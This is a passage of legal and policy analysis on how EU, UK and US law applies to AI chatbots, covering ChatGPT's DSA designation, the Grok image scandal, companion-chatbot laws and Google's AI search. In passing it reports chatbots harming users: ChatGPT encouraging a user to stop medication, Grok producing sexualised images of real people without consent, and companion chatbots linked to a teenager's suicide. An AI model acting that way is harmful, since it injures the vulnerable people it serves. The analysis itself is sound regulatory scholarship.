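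### What OpenAI must do

OpenAI has to complete its first risk assessment under Article 34 by the day the duties begin. The assessment must examine how the company's algorithms, terms of use, advertising and data practices affect each risk, and how people might deliberately manipulate the service. For a chatbot, manipulation should include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

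Chatbots pose different risks from social media platforms. Lorente and Gardhouse point out that ChatGPT can write harmful material on request and adapt it to the person asking, though it has no feed that can push a harmful post to millions of people. They cite a New York Times investigation into how ChatGPT reinforced a vulnerable user's delusions and encouraged the user to stop taking prescribed medication. The Act's category of serious harm to mental well-being covers such a case, and its categories of public security and public health are broad enough to cover help with a biological weapon.

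OpenAI must also assess a new function before deployment if it is likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The Act does not define "critical", and OpenAI often replaces the models behind ChatGPT. If a new model counts as such a function, OpenAI must assess its risks before putting it into ChatGPT in the EU. MLex has reported that designation might significantly affect how fast the company updates its models. If only new features count, OpenAI could introduce a much more capable model between two annual assessments without a prior risk assessment.

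Article 35 then requires measures against the risks that OpenAI has found, and OpenAI initially chooses which to adopt. Some of the Act's examples, such as content moderation, fit a chatbot badly. The Act defines content moderation as action against illegal or forbidden material "provided by recipients of the service", which excludes text the model wrote. Other examples fit well, such as changing a service's design or testing and adapting its algorithms. Barata notes that an AI company implements part of its content policy through technical means rather than written rules. The Commission would therefore have to test ChatGPT as well as read OpenAI's policies to judge whether the measures work.

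OpenAI selects its own auditor for the annual audit under Article 37, as Olaizola Rosenblat notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026). Under the Act, the auditor must not have sold OpenAI related services in the previous twelve months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, OpenAI has one month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to explain how it will carry them out or why it won't.

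Article 39 requires a public, searchable repository of advertisements. The repository must show each ad, who paid for it, which groups it targeted and how many people it reached, until a year after the ad last appeared. This duty became relevant only weeks before the designation, when ChatGPT began showing ads to European users of its Free and Go plans in August 2026. PPC Land reports that OpenAI initially selects ads by the topic of the conversation, the user's general location and the type of device. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failures in its ad repository.

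Under Article 40, researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles the requests because OpenAI's European establishment is in Dublin. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. Researchers outside universities, including those at nonprofits, can obtain data that is already public on the service's interface. Vermeulen and Lemoine count this access as an advantage of the designation, but it is less useful for ChatGPT than for a social network because most conversations are private. Requests for internal data have also started slowly elsewhere. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by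 the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six of them.

OpenAI may also have to pay for its own supervision. Article 43 lets the Commission charge an annual fee of up to 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. A company with a net income of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million, and a company that makes a loss would pay nothing, however many users it has. OpenAI made large losses in 2025, so it would owe no fee based on that year's results. A loss does not reduce the DSA's cap on fines, which is 6% of turnover.

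These duties take time to enforce. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings five months later and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risk of illegal products. On the same schedule, a fine for a poor first risk assessment of ChatGPT would come around the end of August 2028. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models it covered.

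### Whether the duties cover conversation

Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reported that the Commission described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts and queries, including by searching the web. That description does not settle whether the Act's duties cover answers ChatGPT gives without searching. Politico's reporters, whom Stan cites, think the designation does not cover most conversations. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the decision does not appear to separate the product's functions. They compare it with the designation of Snapchat, which the Commission based on the app's social network, not its private messages.

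Lorente and Gardhouse would treat the whole chatbot as a search engine. In their view, a model trained on much of the internet stores knowledge in a way that resembles an index, and it serves the same purpose when it answers from memory. The analogy reasonably describes what users want but fits the statute poorly, because Article 3(j) requires a search of websites and a model answering from memory does not perform one. The AI Act's recital also refers specifically to chatbots that search.

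Vermeulen and Lemoine offer a more promising argument. Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", and the chat function could be such a system even if it is not itself a search engine. Search and conversation share an interface, and ChatGPT moves between them without the user having to ask, which supports this reading. PPC Land reports that the Commission also has the power to investigate the functions behind a designated service and any related system. But the Act does not define "related systems", so OpenAI could reply that a long private conversation in which ChatGPT never searches has nothing to do with its search engine, just as a private message on Snapchat has little to do with the public posts.

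A more basic objection is that the Act does not cover generated text at all. The DSA's three kinds of intermediary all handle information that a user provides. Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that a language model does not fit, because the model, not the user, produces the text. They relied on a Court of Justice ruling about eBay, under which a company can lose its status as a host if it stops being neutral, for instance by promoting its users' offers, and a company that writes the content itself goes further than that.

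Lorente and Gardhouse accept that ChatGPT's answers do not come from users, but reply that it also stores prompts and custom GPTs, which do. That may be enough to make ChatGPT a host of those prompts, although the dangerous material is often in the answers. Article 34 is a stronger basis for covering the answers, because it requires the company behind a top-tier service to assess risks from the service's "design or functioning", regardless of who wrote the text.

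The objection would also leave OpenAI more exposed to lawsuits if it succeeded. If generated text is OpenAI's own, the Act's protection for hosts does not apply to it, and people harmed by an answer can sue under national law without having to overcome that protection. No court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI by February 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026).

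### One election question, with and without web search

Suppose a voter asks ChatGPT which mayoral candidates support a new tram line, a week after one candidate withdrew. If ChatGPT searches the web, it may find the official candidate list and local news reports, and it writes a summary with links. This is a search under Article 3(j). OpenAI has to assess the risk that such answers misstate a candidate's position or rely on a partisan site, because the Act treats effects on elections as a systemic risk. OpenAI might respond by prioritizing official sources for election questions.

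If a voter asks ChatGPT about an election and it answers from memory instead of searching the web, it may name a candidate who has withdrawn and give no source. The voter may not notice the difference, because the interface is the same either way. But when ChatGPT answers from memory, OpenAI's duties under the Digital Services Act depend largely on whether the chat function is a "related system" of the search engine.

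| Duty | Answer with web search | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Apply | Apply if chat is a related system |
| Independent audit | Checks how OpenAI handled the risk | Checks this only if the duty to assess applies |
| Advertising repository | Includes an ad shown with the answer | Probably includes it, since the ad appears on the same interface |
| Access for vetted researchers | They can request data on sources and errors | Depends on whether chat is a related system |

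Stan uses a similar example but separates the cases by subject. A request to name the candidates should fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. The subject is a rough guide at best, since ChatGPT can search the web while discussing how to vote and can list candidates from memory. On the narrow reading, an outdated answer without sources would get less scrutiny than a current one with links, and OpenAI could reduce its obligations by making ChatGPT search less often. These are good practical reasons for the Commission to treat the two functions together, but a court would still need to find support for that in the DSA's text.

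### Beyond the designated service

Even the broad reading applies these duties only to ChatGPT. Many businesses use OpenAI's models through its programming interface, for instance to run a customer-service bot on their own website. People who talk to that bot are not using ChatGPT, and Tech Jacks Solutions notes that a business that deploys OpenAI's technology does not take on these duties. OpenAI could therefore address a risk by adding a filter to ChatGPT while still offering business customers the same model without it.

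The DSA also has no rules on model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. The duty to secure the most capable models comes from the AI Act. OpenAI could publish a model's weights or fail to protect them from theft without breaching its duties under the DSA, unless this increased the risks from ChatGPT itself.

The DSA covers training only through its effects on the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that regulators can use Article 34 to examine choices as early as the selection of training data, because those choices affect what ChatGPT tells its users. If ChatGPT consistently misrepresented one party's candidates, the Commission could ask whether the training data was the cause, and OpenAI might have to retrain the model to correct the problem. But the Commission could not use the DSA to stop OpenAI from training a larger model, or to demand an assessment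 of a model, however capable, that OpenAI uses only for its own research.

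## Grok, companion chatbots and the extension of platform rules to generated content

The Commission could apply the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act (DSA) to ChatGPT only after deciding that ChatGPT was a search engine. It did not have to classify Grok, xAI's chatbot, because Grok was built into X, a social network it had designated as a very large online platform in 2023. Most chatbots are not part of a regulated platform. Britain, the EU and California have changed their laws to cover these chatbots, while American families and officials have turned to product liability and consumer protection law.

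### The Grok images

X users could tag the Grok account under someone's photo and ask it to change the picture. In late 2025 and early 2026, many asked it to undress women and children, and Grok posted the results on X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. That number is an estimate by a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which checked a sample of 20,000 images and scaled up to the roughly 4.6 million Grok had made in eleven days. It includes sexualised images of children whether or not each one was illegal.

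X first put the responsibility on its users, warning in early January that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). It then limited the image tool to paying subscribers. On 14 January, under pressure from European regulators, it announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothes, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*.

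The measures had more effect on X than on Grok. Reuters reporters found in February that Grok's public account had largely stopped producing such images, but that the chatbot still made them in private conversations, even after the reporters told it the person pictured had not consented.

### How a duty on X became a duty about Grok

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the case concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a risk assessment before deploying them. IT-Online reports that the Commission had already sent X a request for information about Grok in September 2025, partly concerning antisemitic posts by the chatbot in mid-2025.

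The Commission chose the DSA partly because it had few other legal tools. The AI Act was not yet fully in force and gave the Commission no direct power over Grok, as heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* explains. But the DSA already required X to assess risks before deploying a critical new function. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* interprets the case as a claim that Grok's text and image tools, and its role in X's recommendations, changed the platform's risks enough to trigger that requirement.

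On this theory, X breached its own duty if it added a risky function without assessing it. The Commission does not have to show that Grok is an intermediary or settle whether a chatbot's output counts as the user's or the company's. The duty also covers the model to some extent, because X cannot assess an image generator without asking what it will produce and which safeguards it has.

Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She distinguishes three variants of Grok and argues that each is either part of X's service or a system related to it. The argument is strongest for the Grok account that posts on X. It is weaker for Grok's separate app and website, which people can use without opening X. X could fairly reply that the Commission designated a social network, not all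 of its owner's products.

X's warning to users is a weaker defence. Punishing people who request illegal images makes sense, but compliance with the DSA depends on what the company foresaw and did to prevent harm. Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, also accused the British government of wanting an excuse for censorship. That objection has some force against the DSA's vaguer categories, such as negative effects on civic discourse, which could push a company to block lawful speech, but much less here, because the images at issue include sexual images of children.

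The Commission had not decided the Grok case when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026. Its €120 million fine against X concerned other matters, including the platform's blue checkmarks. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul that fine, and the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X's action plan, which the Commission accepted in July, is also separate from the Grok case and covers transparency and researchers' access to data (European Commission, 2026, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*).

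### Ofcom's case and the gap it exposed

Ofcom acted two weeks before the Commission. It contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. According to Digital Policy Alert, it announced a behavioural audit in February, in which its researchers would test X and Grok from their own accounts and devices.

Ofcom has since narrowed the investigation. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that X had let some unverified accounts see pornography that should have been behind an age check, and that X fixed this at once when Ofcom raised it. The problem had little to do with Grok. On 14 October, Ofcom dropped the child-protection duties from the case, without making findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content. It had not issued a provisional decision by then.

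Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that interacts only with the user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. The Act's duties on illegal content therefore applied to a Grok image posted on X, but generally not to the same image made alone in the Grok app. If the image was pornographic, Ofcom could require xAI to check the user's age, but it could not use the Act to make xAI stop generating illegal images for adults.

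On the same day, the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a further-reaching investigation into X and xAI under data protection law. It covers how the companies developed Grok as well as how they deployed it. The regulator is examining whether they used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images.

Ofcom's enforcement powers are also slow to use. It can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, but it called this a major step given the effect on freedom of expression. Griffiths (2026) told a House of Lords committee in the letter *Online Safety Act* that a court-led process does not allow "particularly speedy action", and suggested Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent interim changes itself. This power would resemble the one the Commission used to reopen WhatsApp to rival assistants.

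### Britain's new powers over chatbots

The government announced on 16 February 2026 that it would bring all AI chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). In March it proposed amendments that would let it impose those duties later by regulation, rather than writing them into the bill then before Parliament, as Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reported.

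Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on children's safety online, objected that the government's "very broad power is not matched by substance", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). She proposed new offences, including supplying a chatbot without a proper risk assessment. MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026) reports that 31 organisations and individuals supported her.

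The Lords approved her amendments on 18 March. They would have made it an offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, so they would have applied to a developer before anyone posted anything on a platform. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* explains that the government preferred to extend the existing regulatory system. The final Act followed the government's approach.

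Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons took the opposite view in the firm's *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*. He argued that chatbots would need tailored rules, which would complicate a law he considers already too prescriptive. He has a point, because duties written for social networks concern what one user posts and another sees. A chatbot writes something new for each person, so its provider has to prevent harmful answers rather than take down posts.

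The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. Companies must remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of being notified and prevent people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The Act also creates offences aimed at generators of intimate images and of child sexual abuse material, which apply to both individuals and companies, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). Wider duties for chatbots begin only when ministers make the regulations. After the Act passed, Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* still described those regulations as expected.

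Short takedown deadlines worry free-speech groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued against a similar US law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which also gives platforms 48 hours. The EFF's concern is that a platform with so little time to check a complaint may delete lawful images to be safe, and that people can file false complaints to silence critics. The same risks exist in Britain, though they concern platforms more than the companies that build image generators.

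### The EU's ban on nudification systems

Like Britain, the EU now targets the tools that make sexual deepfakes as well as the platforms that spread them. From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the AI Act prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) reports that the ban covers both systems built for that purpose and systems sold without reasonable safety measures against it. The second category matters most for a frontier developer, which is unlikely to market its image generator as a nudification tool. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards.

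The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes the ban as a rule on creating such images that supplements the DSA's rules on distributing them. The Commission used both sets of rules on the first day. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that it sent DSA requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudification apps on their services.

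Enforcement will be hard. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. When the reporters uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites, none refused it because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. The test suggested that the sites' main safeguard is a box in which users confirm that they have consent, but it could not prove that the sites would ignore a real person's refusal, because the picture showed nobody real.

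Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced the DSA against X. The ban and the DSA overlap for Grok on X, but the ban also covers small nudification sites and standalone image generators, to which the DSA's strictest duties do not apply.

### California's law on companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243 focuses more on users' attachment to chatbots than on generated images. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Customer-service bots and most video game characters are exempt.

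The operator of a companion chatbot must:

- tell users that it is an AI, if a reasonable person might think it was human;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

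From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their crisis referrals and protocols. People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York had brought in a narrower law two months earlier, which requires a similar suicide protocol and regular reminders that the companion is not human.

Industry groups, including TechNet, argued that the California bill would burden general-purpose models. This concern is reasonable, because the bill's definition depends on what a chatbot is capable of, and many people talk to ChatGPT as they would to a friend. EFF accepted that preventing suicide is probably a compelling public interest but argued that the bill was too imprecise to satisfy the First Amendment. A court might treat a reminder that a chatbot is not human as a factual disclosure, which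 American law fairly readily allows states to require. The rule on preventing certain conversations is more open to challenge because it depends on their subject.

On the day he signed Senate Bill 243, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, Assembly Bill 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that it would amount to a ban on minors using such products. An operator can meet much of Senate Bill 243 with a filter, a pop-up and a timer. Assembly Bill 1064 would have pressed developers to change their models, because adding a notice does not change what a chatbot is capable of.

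### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

Congress has passed no comparable law on companion chatbots, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began by gathering information. On 11 September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children, before and after release. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement, approve characters, enforce age limits and use what people tell the chatbots.

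The FTC used section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it demand information for a study without suspecting anyone of a violation. Such a study does not require companies to change their products, but the FTC could use what it learns to bring a case under its general power against unfair or deceptive practices. It could do so, for instance, if a company advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers when its own tests showed otherwise. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson presented the study as a way to protect children while keeping America's lead in AI.

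Several companies changed their products over the following months. OpenAI introduced parental controls in late September. On 29 October Character Technologies announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 on Character.AI, citing questions from regulators among its reasons. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. The companies also faced lawsuits, bad publicity and proposed legislation, so the FTC was only partly responsible for these changes.

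States can sue companies as well as question them. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026 under the state's consumer-protection law, alleging that the company had marketed a dangerous product to children.

### Speech or product in American courts

The most influential lawsuit in this debate began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had taken his own life after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. She argued that the app was a defective product and that its makers had failed to warn families of the danger.

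Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. It relied mainly on users' right to receive speech, which does not depend on who or what is speaking. Courts had previously dismissed suits that blamed songs, films or games for a death on First Amendment grounds, and the company argued that they should treat a chatbot the same way.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She held that the company could invoke its users' rights but had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She drew partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which questioned whether a platform expresses anything of its own when it leaves a decision to AI. Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage of the case that chatbot output is speech, but she did not rule that it can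 never be.

She also treated Character.AI as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app, not the ideas it expressed. The distinction goes back to older cases. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), mushroom pickers became seriously ill after relying on a published guide, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The same court accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because pilots use them as technical tools. A missing age check is plainly a design choice. A chatbot's professions of love are harder to classify, because they result from how the company trained and designed the system, but users experience them as words.

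The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, urged the court to allow an immediate appeal. It argued that people choose what a model learns and how it responds, and that other people have a right to read the result. The argument is serious because if output had no protection at all, a government could forbid a chatbot to criticise it. But protection would not necessarily make the developer immune from every suit, because the First Amendment permits liability for some speech, such as defamation.

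In the same month as Conway's ruling, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case. ChatGPT had generated a false claim, in response to a journalist, that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. A warning can therefore protect a developer under defamation law, but it may not be enough under product law if a safer design was available, so product law gives developers more reason to change the model.

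In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case before trial, along with similar suits in other states, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, made a more direct claim about a model when they sued OpenAI in California that August. They alleged that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and designed the model to encourage dependence. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards in breach of its terms. If a court accepted the parents' theory, a jury could judge how a developer trained and tested a frontier model, which neither Ofcom nor the Commission has yet done in the Grok cases.

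### Speed and reach compared

| Measure | Timing | Effect on companies | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU case on Grok | Opened January 2026; undecided in early December | X had already restricted image editing | X and functions built into it |
| Ofcom case on X | Opened January 2026; no findings by mid-October | X announced restrictions two days later | Illegal content on X |
| UK power over chatbots | Ten weeks from announcement to law | Depends on later regulations | Set by those regulations |
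| EU nudification ban | About seven months from political deal to application | Most of the largest sites still online on the first day | The generating system |
| California's companion law | Under three months from signature to effect | Requires notices, protocols and limits for minors | Mainly the service |
| FTC orders | Seven weeks to Character.AI's announcement | Contributed to limits on teenagers' use | Information about models and services |
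| *Garcia* | Fifteen months from filing to settlement | Contributed to changes for minors | Potentially the model's design |

Companies moved fastest when they faced a scandal, an investigation and the threat of further action at the same time, and they did so before any authority had found a violation. These changes are also the easiest to reverse. X can loosen its restrictions on Grok as long as no decision requires them, whereas a company that drops the crisis protocol required in California breaks the law.

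Lawsuits over harm to users seem to have pushed developers furthest towards changing the models themselves. In December 2024, two months after Garcia sued, Character Technologies introduced a separate model for users under 18 with stricter limits on romantic content. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental-health experts, and that unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations had fallen by 65 to 80 per cent. No court had ordered either company to make these changes, and both also had commercial reasons for making them.

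Models that anyone can download are harder to influence in these ways. Mantzarlis reports that at least two nudification sites send photos to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. An authority can order such a site to close, but another operator can download the same model and remove any safeguards its developer built in.

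## AI search: one service under both laws

Grok and the companion chatbots drew regulators' attention because of harmful content, and competition law played little part in those cases. In search, authorities and complainants are using both competition law and content regulation against the same product. Google uses AI to answer searches with material from publishers' articles, and readers may then not visit the publishers' sites. Competition authorities are examining whether this practice misuses market power, while media groups argue under the Digital Services Act (DSA) that it threatens media pluralism.

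### AI answers and publishers' traffic

Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above the ordinary links. AI Mode is a conversational search that splits one question into several searches and returns a single answer (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). Both use grounding, in which the system retrieves current web pages and a language model writes the answer from them. Publishers supply much of the material but earn money mainly when people visit their sites.

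The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of visits to search pages with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on about 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. The summaries probably do not explain the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for questions, many of which need only a short answer anyway. Google called the study's method flawed. It wrote in August 2025 that total clicks from search to websites had been roughly stable over the year, but it did not publish the figures.

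News sites seem to have lost more than that suggests. The analytics company Chartbeat found that Google search sent about a third fewer visits to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to a Reuters Institute report from January 2026. That comparison may overstate the decline, because the United States held a presidential election in November 2024 and interest in news was unusually high. Some readers had also moved to chatbots. AI summaries very likely reduce clicks on the searches where they appear, but nobody outside Google can say how much of the overall decline they caused.

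France could provide a cleaner test. Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode there on 22 July 2026, more than a year after it brought AI Overviews to Germany and Italy. Researchers could compare French sites before and after the launch with similar sites in countries where nothing changed that month.

### The Commission's antitrust case

The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google's use of publishers' content breaches Article 102. Google's share of search makes dominance fairly easy to show, so the dispute is about abuse. One theory is that Google imposes unfair terms, because publishers could not keep their articles out of AI Overviews without damaging their ordinary search listings. The other is that Google gains an unfair advantage over rival AI developers. A newspaper can block OpenAI's crawler, the software that collects web pages, and ask for payment,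 but it can hardly block Google's without disappearing from Google Search.

The investigation also covers YouTube. People who upload videos have to let Google train AI models on their content, while YouTube's terms bar other developers from training on it. This part of the case concerns training data, whereas most competition cases against AI developers have been about distribution.

Google introduced a worldwide opt-out from its AI search features in June 2026 and promised that using it would not affect ordinary rankings. The Commission then asked publishers, in a questionnaire due back by 28 August, whether they planned to use the opt-out and what would persuade them to. It also asked about Google's decision in May to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode into one experience. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the dilemma for publishers,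 whose readers may never click if they stay in, but who lose visibility on the part of the page people see first if they leave.

Five French publisher groups added a complaint on 29 October, with evidence gathered since the July launch. Rijo notes that their public statement contains no traffic figures. France's daily newspapers had already complained to the national competition authority in August, according to Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026). The newspapers want the authority to make Google pay for the content, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*.

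The Commission's investigation remained open at the end of October and could still lead to a fine or a binding change to Google's practices. The Commission had not ruled on AI Overviews under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) either. On 23 July it found that Google had broken the Act by favouring its own services, including flight and hotel search, and fined it €460 million. That decision made no finding on AI Overviews, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026).

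### Britain's conduct requirements

Britain has gone further because Google's strategic market status in search lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set rules for the company without proving an abuse. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, requires Google to let publishers keep content collected for search out of its generative AI. Google may not rank a publisher lower in ordinary search results, or display its pages differently there, for using this control.

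The control covers training and fine-tuning as well as grounding, and it applies to AI services outside search, such as the Gemini assistant. Publishers had warned that Google could otherwise avoid an opt-out from grounding by fine-tuning a model on the same articles. Within search, Google must let publishers withhold single pages or whole sections of a site from grounding. It must also give them detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI features, and take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately.

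A British competition rule therefore affects how Google trains its models, whereas the DMA's duties to open products to rivals rarely affect training. The British rule restricts only what the models may be trained on and does not address their capability or safety.

Google planned to launch part of the new control in June but told the CMA that page-level controls would need the full nine-month implementation period, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*. That period ends in March 2027, counted from the decision. The CMA rejected requests for even finer controls. Some publishers had wanted to opt out of AI Overviews and AI Mode separately, because they felt unable to opt out of the more prominent of the two.

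The CMA has not ordered Google to pay for content. It expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers in negotiations, but a single newspaper gains little if Google can summarise the same news from another publisher. Publishers would have more bargaining power if they withheld their articles together, but such an agreement among rivals could itself breach competition law. The CMA has left open further measures to secure "a fair exchange of value".

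A second requirement followed on 17 June. Under the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), Google must rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. Wraight (2026) reported in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* that in early November the CMA was still considering a third requirement, on users' choice of search engine.

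### Media pluralism under the DSA

Google Search came under the DSA's strictest duties in 2023. Article 34 requires Google to assess systemic risks, including "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on the freedom and pluralism of the media. Because the duty covers foreseeable effects, Google must consider the risk before newspapers close. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that an assessment should examine how an AI service chooses and cites sources, because those choices affect which publishers people see. Their argument applies to ChatGPT as well as Google.

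Media groups have tried to start a DSA case through national regulators. A German alliance of media associations and campaign groups complained about AI Overviews in September 2025, and Italy's newspaper publishers did so the following month. The regulators can pass these complaints to the Commission, which alone can enforce the DSA's strictest duties, but the Commission does not have to open proceedings in response.

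The complainants have to show more than lost revenue, because a drop in traffic could damage one publisher without making the media less diverse, particularly if readers find other outlets. Their argument is stronger if small or local publishers lose the most, or if AI answers repeatedly cite the same few sources. Outsiders can sample search pages to see which sources the answers cite, but Google holds the records of what users saw and clicked.

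AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group, is trying to obtain that kind of evidence. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that it is using the DSA's procedure for vetted researchers to investigate whether AI Overviews take clicks from news sites and weaken media pluralism. Neither the research nor the complaints amount to a finding that Google has broken the DSA.

### How a result under one law could help under the other

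The British and EU competition cases already have one useful link. Google announced a worldwide opt-out on the day the CMA ordered it to offer one in Britain, and within weeks the Commission was asking publishers whether the opt-out worked. Links between competition law and the DSA are possible but do not yet exist.

If AlgorithmWatch obtains good data, its results could help the Commission's antitrust team show that AI Overviews harm publishers. Vetted researchers must publish their findings, so a competition authority could use them without waiting for other regulators to share confidential files. A fall in clicks is evidence of harm, but under Article 102 the Commission must also show that Google's terms were unfair or that its conduct departed from normal competition.

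The engagement figures that Google must give British publishers could serve as evidence in the EU. A publisher could use them to show the Commission how often AI answers used its articles and how rarely readers clicked through, and media groups could use them in a DSA complaint. They would be most useful if Google also gave them to publishers in the EU.

Google could also cite the opt-out as a measure to reduce the risk to media pluralism under Article 35 of the DSA, though that argument is only partly convincing. An opt-out gives publishers a choice, which is what the CMA wanted, but if many serious newspapers use it, AI answers will draw on a narrower and perhaps worse set of sources. Showing more links or a wider range of outlets might address that risk better. The Commission could accept the same opt-out as a remedy in its antitrust case and still find it inadequate under the DSA.

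Google's risk assessment could also become evidence in the competition case. If the company acknowledged that AI Overviews threaten smaller publishers, complainants would quote it. Google therefore has a reason to describe the risk cautiously, which makes independent research more valuable.

### The order to share search data

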